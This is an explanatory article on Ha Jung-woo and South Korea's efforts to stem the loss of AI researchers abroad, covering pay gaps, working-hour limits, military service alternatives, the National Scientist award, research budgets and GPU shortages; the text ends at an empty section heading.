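# Ha Jung-woo on AI talent, brain drain and research funding in Korea

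## Who Ha Jung-woo is and why he says Korea loses its AI researchers

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who led artificial intelligence (AI) research at Naver, the country's dominant internet company. In June 2025 he became the first senior presidential secretary for AI. He argues that Korea began training AI specialists early but then failed to keep them. This departure of trained people for work abroad is commonly called brain drain. It is usually measured by net outflow, the number who leave minus the number who arrive.

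Korea has had a net outflow of AI workers in almost every year since 2010. It is less certain why they leave and what share of them do research rather than ordinary software work. The choice of remedy depends on both. Higher pay and better laboratories can each keep only the people who leave for lack of them.

### Career

Ha studied computer science at Seoul National University, where he also earned his doctorate, and joined Naver's research arm in 2015. He then led Clova AI Research and Naver AI Lab, according to SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, and later headed the company's AI Innovation and Future AI centres. President Lee Jae-myung brought him into government on 15 June 2025. The Korea Times (2025) reported at the time that Ha had overseen the development and sale of Naver's Korean large language model, the type of system that underlies chatbots.

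Lee created the post of senior secretary for Ha. Lee's chief of staff said the president wanted to give authority to a private-sector expert who knew the field. In that post, Ha coordinated policy and could press for measures and announce them, but ministries, above all the Ministry of Science and ICT, ran the programmes.

He stayed ten months, until Lee accepted his resignation on 28 April 2026. A day later, the ruling Democratic Party presented him as its candidate for a parliamentary by-election in Busan. He lost on 3 June by 1,382 votes, with 41.26% against 42.96% for the independent Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative People Power Party, according to The Korea Times' *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory* (2026).

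The resignation drew sharp criticism. *Regretful departure of AI aide* (2026), a Korea Times editorial, argued that AI policy needs continuity above most things and recalled that both Lee and Ha had earlier seemed to rule out the candidacy. A cloud industry official told Digital Today that the decision was "extremely bewildering" while two projects were still unfinished: the national computing centre and the independent foundation model project, a state-backed competition among Korean teams to build their own large AI models. Ha's defenders answered that AI policy needs legislation and that he could do more for it in parliament. The editorial gave this some credit but said the ruling party was already strong there, so one more seat would add little.

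Later events supported the critics. In early August, Ha's old post and the post of standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AI strategy council) were still empty, and 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, reported growing concern in industry and universities. Ha took the vice chair's post on 30 August. Asked the next day about the council's shortcomings, he named the tasks that had moved too slowly during the leadership gap, according to 최 and 안 (2026), in *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*. He also credited the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, with keeping the council's work going in the meantime. On 8 September he made much the same point as his critics had in April, saying that consistent policy was very important because the years to 2030 are the "golden time" of AI competition, as 안 reported in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책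 연속성·실행력 중요"* (2026).

### What Ha has said about the causes

Ha has made only a few short recorded statements about brain drain. His slides for an April 2024 talk, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (하, 2024), cover chips, foreign governments' AI spending and Korea's dependence on foreign technology, but do not mention brain drain.

He raised the subject that August in an interview with MLex, a news service on regulation. The interview, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (Yoo, 2024), is mostly about investment and law. Ha warned that Korea was close to losing the race for "sovereign AI", a nation's ability to build AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. He said that Korea had been "very fast" to start training people, in 2019, but that "they are leaving the country", and he didn't explain why.

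The claim about early training is true of Korea's digital workforce, but less so of the kind of researcher OpenAI or Google would hire. *주요국 AI 인재 양성 및 유치 정책*, a study by 윤 and 진 for Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, dates the first national AI strategy to December 2019. Governments then set targets of 100,000 core AI and software specialists in 2020, 413,000 software workers in 2021 and a million "digital talents" in 2022. These broad programmes included schoolchildren and people already in work. Policy turned towards advanced specialists only from 2023.

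In February 2025 Ha said in The Asia Business Daily's article *Only One-Tenth of U.S. Salaries* that researchers must be free to set their own hours to stop the outflow. When researchers facing a paper deadline reach Korea's legal limit of 52 working hours a week, he said, their office computers shut down, and they carry on secretly at home and get no recognition for the work. In the same article Kim Seong-hoon, chief executive of the AI start-up Upstage, blamed pay. He had tried to recruit Koreans from Silicon Valley and found a salary gap of about ten to one.

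Ha gave his fullest account on 7 November 2025, as senior secretary, at a press briefing on the government's new talent plan. He accepted that higher pay in some countries explains part of the outflow, but said it was not the "whole story", as The Korea Times reported in *Korea to launch 'national scientists' program to curb AI talent exodus*. Other factors he listed were colleagues, the quality of the research environment and, "above all", whether a researcher can keep growing. He considered the most fundamental issues to be whether researchers can concentrate on research and whether society respects their profession.

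These statements are consistent, but Ha's emphasis shifts with his position. Until June 2025 he spoke as an executive of Naver, which competes for the same researchers. Korean firms told the government in 2024, in a passage that 윤 and 진 reproduce, that the very best people go to the United States and Canada, the next best go to Naver and its rival Kakao, and even large manufacturers hardly see an AI specialist. Naver thus stood to gain from looser rules on working hours, and as an employer it had reason to prefer a change the state could grant to raises it would have to pay for itself. Ha also knew first-hand the working life he described, so his interest is a reason to look for other evidence rather than to dismiss him. By November he was speaking for a government that, as he conceded, would find immediate pay rises difficult, which gave him a new reason to stress causes other than pay.

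Since his return, he has said little about Korea's loss of AI researchers. The priorities he announced on 31 August 2026 were to pool national resources to make Korea one of the top three AI powers, speed up the use of AI in industry and government, and widen public access to it (Jie, 2026, *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*). According to 안's report on his inaugural address, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"* (2026), he mentioned talent only in connection with regional industry.

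### The outflow in figures

The longest data series comes from the Bank of Korea, the central bank. In December 2025 it reported a net outflow of AI workers in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). In 2024, about 11,000 Korean AI workers, or 16% of the total, were abroad, while about 57,000 worked in Korea. The share abroad was about six percentage points higher than in other fields. The bank counts people with skills in big data, cloud computing, deep learning and related fields, so most of them are probably engineers rather than researchers. The 11,000 figure is a total that built up over many years.

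Korean commentators most often quote Korea's rank of 35th among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Korea had a net outflow of 0.36 AI workers per 10,000 people in 2024, up from 0.30 the year before, while Germany had a net inflow of 2.13 and the United States one of 1.07. The think tank of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry publicised these numbers in June 2025, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens*. However, the same newspaper's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness* gives the rate as 0.36 per 100,000 people, which would make the loss ten times smaller. This discrepancy does not affect the rank, but the rate cannot be reliably converted into a headcount until the unit is confirmed. Like the Bank of Korea's series, these figures cover AI workers in general.

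The best source on researchers in a stricter sense is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors by their work, such as papers, datasets and models. Zeki found about 5,960 of them in Korea in 2025, compared with 220,520 in the United States. Korea's net flow that year, as a 12-month rolling average, was −1.75, compared with zero for Japan and −16.92 for India. If the underlying counts are monthly, Korea had a net loss of about 21 people over the year, or roughly one in 280.

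This is a much smaller loss than talk of an exodus suggests, but a net figure can hide larger movements in both directions, and a handful of departures can cripple a team. It may also miss people who leave before they have published anything. Moon Song-cheon, an emeritus professor at the Korean science university KAIST, told The Asia Business Daily that promising students go abroad to learn from excellent professors and then find it hard to come back. The number of people who planned to move abroad after earning a doctorate in Korea rose from 592 in 2023 to 658 in 2024 and 709 in 2025, according to *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026), a report by the research institute of the steelmaker POSCO. These are plans rather than moves, and the report does not separate AI from other subjects.

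None of these counts measures how many Koreans go to US firms. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2025 that of some 33,000 AI workers who changed country, 26% went to the United States and under 1% to Korea, but that covers all nationalities. The evidence on Koreans is anecdotal, and it includes moves to Japanese companies as well as American ones. The Asia Business Daily's *In Pangyo Cafes, Headhunters Are Handing Out Business Cards*, from July 2025, describes Seoul National University graduates heading to Apple and Meta, and a core developer who left Kakao for a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank. It also quotes a Naver Cloud representative on interns who leave after about a year for Silicon Valley or large Japanese companies.

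Stanford HAI found that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States also fell, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on the same rolling average. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) reported that cross-border moves by people with doctorates in any field fell 19%, with English-speaking destinations losing ground to continental Europe. Korea's researchers may have become easier to keep for reasons unrelated to Korean policy, so better retention would not by itself show that the policy worked.

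### Pay and the other causes

The pay gap is real, but the best-known figures for it are rough. Korean reports contrast an average salary for "AI talent" of 80 million won in Korea with 400 million won in the United States. Both figures come from the salary website Levels.fyi and are for software engineers, not AI researchers. The Korean figure is a national average, while the American one is what developers at the upper end earn in Silicon Valley, the most expensive part of the American market. The same article by The Asia Business Daily also gives a comparison closer to researchers. People with a master's degree or doctorate start at little more than 100 million won at best at Samsung, LG or SK, against 500 to 600 million at the large foreign technology companies. 권 puts the salary of a new AI PhD at about 41 million won in Korea and $114,000 in the United States, a ratio of nearly four.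 Estimates of the ratio range from about four to six, and for the few people Upstage tried to hire it was ten.

The Bank of Korea measured the wage premium, which is how much more an AI worker earns than other workers in the same country. It was 6% in Korea in 2024, against 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada and 15% in Britain, France and Australia. A low premium means that Korean employers pay little extra for AI skills, but it doesn't measure what a Korean would gain by moving. Oh Sam-il, who heads the bank's employment research team, saw a link between pay and moves abroad, and partly blamed Korea's rigid wage structure. 권 adds that fewer people leave Korea from the specialisms with higher premiums. This is the strongest evidence that pay is a cause, but it is a correlation, and the better-paid specialisms may also offer better research conditions.

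Ha's other causes are harder to test, because none of these data sets measures colleagues, laboratories or social respect. The support for them comes from testimony. Months before Ha's briefing, the Chamber of Commerce's think tank blamed short-term evaluation, poor research infrastructure and few chances for international collaboration, as well as seniority pay. But it speaks for employers and, like Ha, wanted exceptions to the 52-hour limit. 권 cites an analysis of Koreans in Silicon Valley, many of whom said they would return for jobs with AI supercomputers and large research projects, but not for a modest research grant. That fits Ha's emphasis on the research environment better than an explanation based on wages alone.

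Low pay and lack of recognition also overlap as explanations. Kim Janghyun, a doctoral candidate who was going to work at Apple, complained to The Asia Business Daily that most large Korean companies set salaries by seniority and give little weight to research achievements. Ha was probably right that money is not the only reason researchers leave, but the evidence for it is stronger than for anything else on his list.

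### How the November 2025 talent plan came about

The plan that Ha presented in November began in the science ministry. On 12 August 2025 the ministry convened a task force of officials and outside experts to find ways to keep scientists and engineers in Korea and attract others from abroad, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kyung Kyehyun*. Its chairs were Koo Hyukchae, the first vice minister, and Kyung Kyehyun, a former head of Samsung Electronics' semiconductor business. Nine ministries and agencies, including those for finance, education, justice and defence, sent director-level officials, and 23 experts joined them. The science ministry needed the other ministries because it does not control visas, military service or university posts.

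Kyung opened the meeting with a diagnosis very close to the one Ha gave three months later. He said Korea was not attractive to scientists and engineers because they lack the legal status, social respect and steady income that doctors have there, while other countries offer them freedom, diversity and easy movement between jobs. Ha told the November briefing that "our task force team" had begun from these problems, so by then Ha's account of the causes was also the government's. It covered science and engineering as a whole, not just AI.

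The ministry had meant to finish the plan in September, but the government announced it on 7 November. Its main parts were an award for leading researchers, joint posts in universities and industry, support for research after retirement, a fund for corporate researchers, less paperwork, a review of military service rules, more AI-focused science schools in the regions, and a drive to bring in 2,000 foreign scientists by 2030, with easier visas for international students.

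## Pay, working conditions and recognition

The November 2025 talent plan offered researchers no direct pay rise, although employers had suggested one nine months earlier. In February 2025 Kim Seong-hoon of Upstage told The Asia Business Daily that the tenfold pay gap he had found when recruiting in Silicon Valley came to about 2 billion won (roughly $1.4 million). He proposed that the state match about half of that, or 1 billion won, and said Korea might then build better models than OpenAI's.

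China offered a precedent in the computer scientist Yao Qizhi, known abroad as Andrew Yao, who had taught at leading American universities. He went home in 2004 after the Chinese government promised him "anything you want", and set up an elite computer science class at Tsinghua University. But Yao trains students who go on to work all over the country, whereas Kim was asking the state to pay part of the wage bills of private companies, including his own. The tenfold gap implies that Upstage could offer about 200 million won. Even with the subsidy, it would have had to pay roughly five times that from its own funds. A hundred such hires would have cost the state 100 billion won a year, and researchers who had stayed in Korea would have seen the state pay returners several times their own wage.

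### Indirect routes to better pay

At the November briefing, Ha proposed three alternatives to immediate pay rises, according to The Korea Times: letting professors and students hold industry posts while keeping their university places, creating a development fund for corporate researchers, and supporting more research after retirement.

Joint posts come closest to a pay rise, because a professor who also works for a company can earn a second income, presumably paid by the company, without leaving the university. Ha expected joint posts to bring industrial problems into teaching and to help narrow the pay gap with foreign institutions. They would do little for full-time researchers at Naver or Upstage, who already draw a company salary. Professors with two employers also have less time for students.

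The corporate fund is meant for those full-time researchers. In his reported remarks, Ha does not say who would pay into it or whether it could be spent on salaries, so it is unclear how far it would close the gap.

Support after retirement would benefit older scholars, presumably at the state's expense. It addresses the loss of professors near the end of their careers, whereas Ha usually describes the loss of graduates to Apple or Meta. China had recruited Korean professors close to retirement on exceptional terms, according to the Financial News editorial *Nurturing Scientific Talent Must Not End with Short-Lived, Superficial Measures* (2025).

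It is unclear whether the joint posts, the corporate fund or the post-retirement support has started. The science ministry completed a five-year talent plan on 31 August 2026, four months after Ha resigned as senior secretary. Neither Money Today's *20 'National Scientists of Korea' to be announced in December* nor 박 (2026), in *과학장학생 3000명→1만 명으로…기초연구 지역할당도*, mentions any of the three among the plan's measures.

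### The 52-hour limit

Ha's most specific request, made in February 2025, was to let AI researchers set their own hours. Korean law allows 40 regular hours and 12 hours of overtime a week.

In his example of computers that shut down before a paper deadline, Ha complains that the limit on working hours interrupts work at the worst moment and that the hours researchers then work at home go unrecognised. Letting researchers choose their hours would end the interruptions, but the extra hours would be recognised only if employers also recorded and paid for them. Ha does not discuss this in his published remarks.

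Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor of big data at Kyung Hee University, told The Asia Business Daily that the limit makes Korean researchers less competitive. He said someone has to monitor a model continuously while it trains, and asked whether the developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had kept to 52 hours. The monitoring argument is fairly weak, since a team of reasonable size can work in shifts. Ha's paper deadline is a better example, because a researcher cannot easily hand over a half-finished argument to a colleague.

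Korea's two main union federations opposed a similar exemption for chip engineers that winter. They argued that it would endanger workers' health, that other industries would soon want the same, and that the law was already flexible enough. The last argument had some merit, because the Labour Standards Act already allowed discretionary hours in research and development. Under this arrangement, the employer and a workers' representative agree in writing how many hours to count, and the researcher decides when and how to do the work. Much of what Ha wanted was therefore possible without a new law if staff representatives agreed, but an exemption would have removed the need for their consent.

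Ha did not get the exemption through the talent plans. The measures he listed in November 2025 did not include an exemption, and neither do the measures Money Today and 박 list from the August 2026 plan.

### Military service

Nearly all Korean men have to serve in the military, usually for 18 to 21 months, which can interrupt a young scientist's research. Park (2026) explains in *Military duty alternative revives for large conglomerates after 14 years* that graduates with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering can instead spend three years at an approved research site.

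In 2013 the government stopped assigning these researchers to large companies, because it wanted them to work for smaller ones. It also restricted moves from small companies to large ones during service, according to 비즈한국's *Stop Wasting Time*. A man who wanted to do AI research at a large company could therefore rarely count that work as his service. Critics said the rule drove some people abroad.

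In November 2025 Ha said only that reform was under consideration. At a later meeting between President Lee and young scientists, Ha said he was in talks with the Military Manpower Administration, which runs conscription, and that the defence minister was open to change. The government could quickly readmit large companies by decree and administrative notice, but a wider expansion of alternative service would take longer because parliament would have to amend the Military Service Act.

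The government took the quick option in June 2026, after Ha had left, when the Military Manpower Administration issued its notice for 2027. 윤 (2026) reported in *AI 연구하며 병역 이행…대기업 병역 특례 14년 만에 다시 열린다* that the notice set aside 240 places for AI researchers with master's degrees, half of them at large companies. These are a small part of the 6,300 alternative-service places in industry announced for 2027, a total given by 오 (2026) in *병무청, 인공지능·방산·반도체 등 첨단산업 중심 산업지원인력 6300명 배정*. The arrangement for large companies runs from 2027 to 2029.

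Even so, the companies may not fill their 120 places. By September the science ministry had recommended nine laboratories, which together requested only 81 people. To qualify, a company must spend at least 5% of its sales on research and development, work in a field where it does not compete directly with smaller firms, and show objective research results. Some large companies applied unsuccessfully. The Straits Times' *South Korea reopens military service alternative for AI talent* (2026) attributed the shortfall to these criteria. Hwang Jung-a, the ruling-party lawmaker who obtained the list, called them too rigid and asked for the scheme to be opened more boldly.

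Most of the 81 places are also probably not for the teams that lose the most people to OpenAI or Google. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 이공계 대기업 9개 연구소 'AI병역특례' 81명 선정*, lists how many people each laboratory requested. Five LG Electronics laboratories account for 61 of the places, and three of the five specialise in clothing, water and food science, though the appliance maker's AI research may be good. Two Samsung Electronics laboratories, SAIT and Samsung Research, asked for five people between them. The other places are at HD Hyundai Robotics and the medical equipment maker Samsung Medison. Naver is not on the list. The Military Manpower Administration still had to make the final selection and could change the numbers.

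Men who get a place benefit because they can keep doing research, with a large company's equipment, at an age when they might otherwise have to stop. The scheme also keeps them in Korea for three years, but it does not affect what they would earn abroad afterwards. It may become less appealing, because President Lee has proposed cutting ordinary service from 18 months to 10, according to Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*. The research alternative, now twice as long as the shortest ordinary service, would then be more than three times as long.

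Concerns about fairness could make it hard to extend the scheme beyond 2029. Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea plans to phase out military service exemptions for athletes, artists* that the Military Manpower Administration proposed in October 2026 to reduce and eventually abolish the special arrangements for athletes and artists. The government will find it awkward to widen an alternative for AI researchers while it closes one for Olympic medallists and musicians.

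### The National Scientist of Korea award

When Ha presented this award in November 2025, he said the government would choose about 20 scholars a year, or 100 over five years. The science ministry settled the details in the August 2026 plan. The award has two tiers.

The leader tier is for scientists and engineers aged 55 or under who hold Korean citizenship and work in Korea at a university, a state research institute or a company. The ministry will choose 20 in 2026 and 100 by 2030. Each receives up to 100 million won a year for three years, with a possible two-year extension that depends on a review in the third year.

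The next-generation tier starts in 2027 and pays 50 million won a year. University and institute researchers qualify if they started their first appointment within the past ten years, and company researchers if they have at least a master's degree and no more than 15 years' research experience. Money Today reports a target of 1,000 people by 2030, with 200 selected each year. Only 800 would be selected by 2030 at that rate, so the ministry will either have to select more people each year or reach the target in 2031.

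Candidates for the leader tier need a nomination. Each institution can nominate up to three people, according to 구 (2026), in *55세 이하 국가대표 과학자 20명 뽑는다”…5년간 연구비 5억 지원*. Candidates can also be recommended by a group of three or more internationally known scholars, or by a committee that searches academic data to find them. Reviewers first compare candidates within each field and then make a final selection. They consider past work, the likelihood of world-class results over the next five to ten years, and the candidate's contribution to the country. Applications closed on 12 October, and the ministry plans to announce the first 20 names in mid-December 2026.

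The money is for research, not salary, though the rules on spending it are looser than for ordinary grants. 송 (2026) reported in *국가대표급 과학자 키운다…5년간 '국가과학기술자' 100명 선정* that winners can use it for research, conferences, training younger scientists and personnel costs. Personnel costs could include a research assistant's wages. Even if a winner could take it all as pay, 100 million won would cover a twentieth of the 2 billion won gap that Kim described. All five years of funding would cover a quarter of the gap for a single year.

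The sum is also small as research funding. For 2026, 과학기술정보통신부 (2025), the science ministry, offered "leader researcher" grants of about 800 million won a year, and about 1.6 billion for the very best. It chose 18 new recipients that year, according to Digital Today's *MSIT selects 18 leader researchers for nine year support*. The award would add little to the laboratory budget of a scientist who already has such a grant. Korea also has a prize that pays the winner personally. The chemist Cheon Jin-woo of Yonsei University received 300 million won with the state's top science prize in 2026, according to *한국을 물밑에서 움직이는 과학자* (정, 2026).

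The National Scientist award is distinctive for the honour it carries. Winners receive a certificate from the president, meet the president once a year, advise on research policy and get fast-track treatment at the border. These honours follow from Ha's view that researchers need society's respect as well as money.

Few of the leaders will be AI researchers, because the reviewers aim to balance the 16 fields of the national science classification, and an even split would give each field about six of the 100 places. The next-generation tier is likely to matter more for AI, since it is ten times larger and open to early-career company researchers.

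### Will the award last?

Two days after Ha's briefing, Financial News welcomed the government's measures as overdue but doubted that they would be enough. It repeated a criticism that the award was a rehash of a 2005 scheme. That scheme offered star researchers up to 2 billion won a year, and up to 20 billion in total, in the hope of producing a Nobel Prize. It ran for three years and ended without results after a change of government. The newspaper asked for detailed operating plans to keep the new award from ending the same way.

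The final design partly achieves this. The award is now part of a statutory five-year plan drawn up by 11 ministries. The national research foundation will manage it, and scientific societies and academies will recommend the people who select the winners. At full size the leader tier will cost at most 10 billion won a year, so a new government would save little by cancelling it. The next-generation tier is more vulnerable to cancellation, because 1,000 people at 50 million won each would cost 50 billion won.

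But the timetable carries the same political risk as the 2005 scheme's did. Lee's single term ends in June 2030. The last winners will be chosen that year, and their funding could run until 2035, so his successor will decide on most of the two-year extensions. Until the third-year review, a winner can count on only three years of support, which is as long as the 2005 scheme lasted.

The review also fits poorly with the purpose of the award. Experts want the ministry to protect researchers' autonomy rather than manage them for short-term results, according to 구 (2026) in *과학자가 꿈이 되는 사회”…‘국가과학기술자’ 시대 열린다*, a feature produced jointly with a state science foundation. A review after three years could push winners towards safe projects, although much will depend on how strictly the foundation conducts it.

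Whether the award is superficial depends on why researchers leave. A certificate and a modest research fund will rarely make up for a tenfold difference in salary for someone choosing between Upstage and OpenAI. Public recognition and money with few conditions may matter more to a scientist who has a decent post but feels undervalued. However, the leader tier rewards people who have already built successful careers in Korea, many of whom might have stayed anyway. Its age limit also excludes the professors near retirement whom China has recruited. Financial News added that the government's measures would not correct the pull of medical schools, which draw able students away from science before they could qualify for any of these awards.

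One stated aim of the award is to stop talented people from leaving, but Lee Jun-bae, the ministry official in charge of talent policy, told 구 that its success did not depend only on how many world-class scholars it produced. He also wanted the public to see how scientists' achievements affect their own lives, and young people to dream of becoming scientists. The ministry could therefore judge the award a success even if as many AI researchers left Korea as before.

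## Research funding and computing power

At the launch of the November 2025 talent plan, Ha said that Nobel-worthy research takes at least 10 to 20 years of steady work. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Graduate Scholarships to Be Expanded Tenfold*, he called "predictable and continuous support" absolutely necessary and wanted work in many fields to continue "without being swayed by trends".

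Ha was talking about basic science, which he hoped would lead to new inventions when combined with AI. A 20-year horizon suits physics better than language model training, where methods change within months. But AI researchers with offers from abroad also want to know whether a Korean grant or post will still exist next year, and in 2024 some young scientists lost theirs.

### The 2024 cut and the recovery

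The government of Yoon Suk-yeol, Lee's predecessor, cut the state research budget to 26.5 trillion won in 2024. The cut was 9.4% according to science ministry figures in *2026년도 정부 주요 R&D 예산(안) 발표*, a summary by the University of Seoul (서울시립대학교), and about 14% according to 정 (2026), in *R&D 예산 삭감 '후폭풍'…방지대책 어디까지 [정종오의 질문과답]*. These percentages imply 2023 budgets of about 29.2 trillion and 30.8 trillion won respectively.

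Spending has grown quickly since then. The Lee government proposed 35.3 trillion won for 2026, and the final figure was 35.5 trillion. For 2027 it proposed 39.5 trillion, and parliament passed 39.4 trillion on 2 December 2026, as 정 (2026) reported in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. Ha was senior secretary when the government drew up the 2026 budget, but the 2027 increase came after he left.

| Year | State research budget (trillion won) | Change on previous year |
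|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.5 | −9.4% |
| 2025 | 29.6 | +11.5% |
| 2026 | 35.5 | +19.9% |
| 2027 | 39.4 | +11.0% |

These increases are generous but not predictable in Ha's sense. Over the past 20 years the budget grew by an average of 7.2% a year, according to 정 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*, and every change since 2024 has been far from that rate. The government's five-year science plan of June 2026 may make funding steadier. It includes more than 200 trillion won of research spending, as 이 (2026) reported in *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*, and the average per year is slightly above the 2027 level.

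Nothing yet prevents another government from repeating the 2024 cut. In July 2025 Hwang Jung-a and other lawmakers proposed that the state "must endeavour" to spend at least 5% of its total budget on research. The bill sets no penalty for missing that target and is still in committee. The proposed 2027 research budget came to about 4.8% of the total. The science ministry has also agreed with other ministries not to cut projects already under way, but 정 says this is only a shared understanding. An expert he quotes doubts that a binding quota is possible, because the budget ministry and parliament have their own powers over spending, but thinks even a weak clause would be better than none.

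The 2027 budget also fits poorly with Ha's wish to keep research from following trends. It puts 13.7 trillion won, more than a third of the total, into ten strategic technologies, and 4 trillion into AI. Basic research gets 3.6 trillion.

### What the cut did to laboratories

According to 정, the 2024 cut forced postdoctoral and other early-career researchers out of their jobs and took money from many projects already running. He thinks the after-effects are still not over two years later.

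The grant figures support him. According to 정 (2026), in *내년 기초연구사업 잠정 2조9100억, 역대 최대라는데…*, the science ministry expects to award 5,318 new individual basic research grants in 2027, which only brings the number back to about its 2022 level. The 2026 budget proposal also restored a category of small grants, with 115 billion won for about 2,000 projects.

The hiring figures are less clear. 비즈한국's *The Aftermath of the Previous Administration's R&D Budget Cuts Still Persists* reports that new regular hires at 17 agencies under the science ministry fell from 270.5 in 2021 to 177 in 2024 and recovered only to 193 in 2025. But most of the fall came before 2024, when the Yoon government was already holding down public-sector staffing. The count also leaves out the 22 state research institutes for science and technology, and many of the agencies it includes administer research rather than do it.

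### Replacing the Project-Based System

Under the Project-Based System, government research institutes pay part of their staff's wages from contracts they win one project at a time. Teams have to spend time bidding for the next contract to cover their salaries, and they have good reason to propose work that a ministry wants now and that will produce a safe result before the contract ends. Critics therefore blame the system for short-term research. In 2025 the government decided to phase it out after about 30 years, and included the change in the November talent plan.

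Ministers approved the detailed arrangements in June 2026, two months after Ha resigned. The state will pay researchers' full salaries from the institutes' core grants and from projects still running, according to *PBS 폐지 안착 속도…출연연 인건비 전액 지원·신규수탁 제한* (이, 2026). From 2027, all salary money will come under one budget heading. In return, institutes normally won't be able to take new government contracts, though the ministry promised to set criteria for exceptions by the end of 2026.

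As old contracts expire, the government moves their money into core grants for "strategic research projects", which the institutes lead within national missions, according to 전자신문's *[ET시론] 전략연구의 성과를 뒷받침하는 기본연구의 힘* (2026). The institutes still plan these projects around what ministries and industry want, so the reform gives researchers more security than freedom. *과기 국감 'PBS 폐지 후속책·범정부 기술관리' 쟁점으로* (송, 2026) reports that parliament's research service has already listed the weakness of the body that coordinates the projects as an issue for lawmakers to examine.

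Opinion on the reform is divided. In June 2026, *PBS 폐지·예산복원 호평, '관료제 극복' 과제…과학기술 A-학점* (박, 2026) gave the government's science policy an A-minus and praised the end of the Project-Based System and the restored budget. In September, one of the research unions called the reform a failure. It said the strategic projects hardly differed from the old contracts and competed with the institutes' own basic research for money, as 정 (2026) reported in *R&D 예산은 최대, 정책은⋯"밑 빠진 독에 물 붓기" [지금은 과학]*. The union blamed the science, industry and climate ministries for keeping their separate research budgets. By contrast, it said, the state's economics and humanities institutes had made real progress because they all answer to the prime minister's office.

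A second union surveyed 673 institute staff in October. According to 정 (2026), in *이재명정부의 'PBS 폐지'…지지가 분노로 바뀔 것 [지금은 과학]*, 81.9% wanted stable funding and more control over their research and budgets, but 60.6% opposed tighter limits on outside projects. These answers are compatible because staff want to stop depending on contracts for their wages but still be free to take ones that interest them. A union survey may attract the more discontented members, but the majority for stable funding is too large for this to be the only explanation.

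The reform has little direct effect on the researchers Korea most fears losing to OpenAI or Google. Naver and Upstage do not pay their staff through the Project-Based System, and it does not govern professors' salaries either.

### Grants, paperwork and "meaningful failure"

The November plan also promised researchers more freedom in spending grants, less paperwork, and a programme called the NEXT Project, whose evaluators would recognise "meaningful failure" as well as success. By late 2026 the government had carried out parts of this.

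The clearest change is in the 2027 basic research grants, for which the science ministry will stop asking researchers to list how many papers and patents they have produced. A researcher whose experiment failed for an interesting reason will then look less unproductive. But the ministry is also making the final evaluation of its largest grants stricter by requiring a presentation. It is unclear whether any evaluator has yet approved a project as a meaningful failure.

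The ministry will also introduce a ten-year grant for early-career researchers at regional universities, the closest so far to the time span Ha asked for. Each of the 100 recipients will get about 300 million won for equipment in the first year and about 150 million won a year for the next nine, a total of about 1.65 billion won. The grants account for less than 2% of the new basic research projects planned for 2027. The 2027 budget also introduces block funding for universities, which should let them decide more of the spending themselves.

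Paperwork has been harder to reduce. About half of institute researchers said they had avoided challenging research because of the administrative burden, according to 이데일리's *PBS 폐지 추진에도…출연연 연구자 절반 “행정 부담에 도전적 연구 피했다”* (2026). Some of them may have done so before the reforms. The government wants the council that oversees the institutes to handle shared tasks such as audits and recruitment, but 62.9% of staff in the October union survey doubted this would help.

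### Scholarships and stipends

The plan aimed to raise the share of graduate students with state scholarships from 1.3% in 2025 to 10% by 2030. It also promised to extend a monthly payment for master's and doctoral students to 55 universities. Both measures support students when they are deciding whether to stay in research, and often where to do it.

The government has increased funding for scholarships and monthly stipends, but more slowly than the scholarship target requires. Its 2026 proposal raised spending on scholarships for outstanding students by 22%, from 57.3 billion to 69.8 billion won. For 10% of students to have scholarships by 2030, the share would have to grow by about 50% a year. The stipend budget rose faster, from 60 billion to 83 billion won. It is unclear how many of the 55 universities were paying the stipend by late 2026.

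As a smaller measure, the education ministry's 2026 proposal included 15.9 billion won to select able undergraduates and support them through mentoring, training and research, partly to keep them from leaving the country.

### The shortage of computing

AI researchers also need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which they train and run models. In early 2025, Korean universities had very few good ones. KAIST had about 40 GPU servers for national projects, but only two contained Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for advanced work, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"Even Those Are Secondhand" Only 2 Units at Korea's Top KAIST*. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs. KAIST had also recently received a second-hand server as a gift.

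Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said researchers there join a waiting list for H100s. A laboratory runs several projects at once, so researchers have to divide the same machines between government work and their own ideas. Oh Seung-pil, chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT, said people now regard professors who can get GPUs as competent.

In November 2025, Ha called the 260,000 Nvidia GPUs that Korea had just arranged to buy "vital infrastructure" for students and researchers. The Korea Times reported that the GPUs would go to domestic research teams that lacked enough computing power.

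Most of the 260,000 GPUs will probably go elsewhere. The national AI action plan, which the AI strategy council and the science ministry published in February 2026, sets a target of at least 50,000 GPUs for the state by the end of 2028. That is about a fifth of the total, and the rest appear to be for companies. The plan gave the ministry until the end of 2026 to decide how to share out the state's GPUs, so when Ha spoke, the government had not yet settled how many would go to university laboratories.

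### What universities have received

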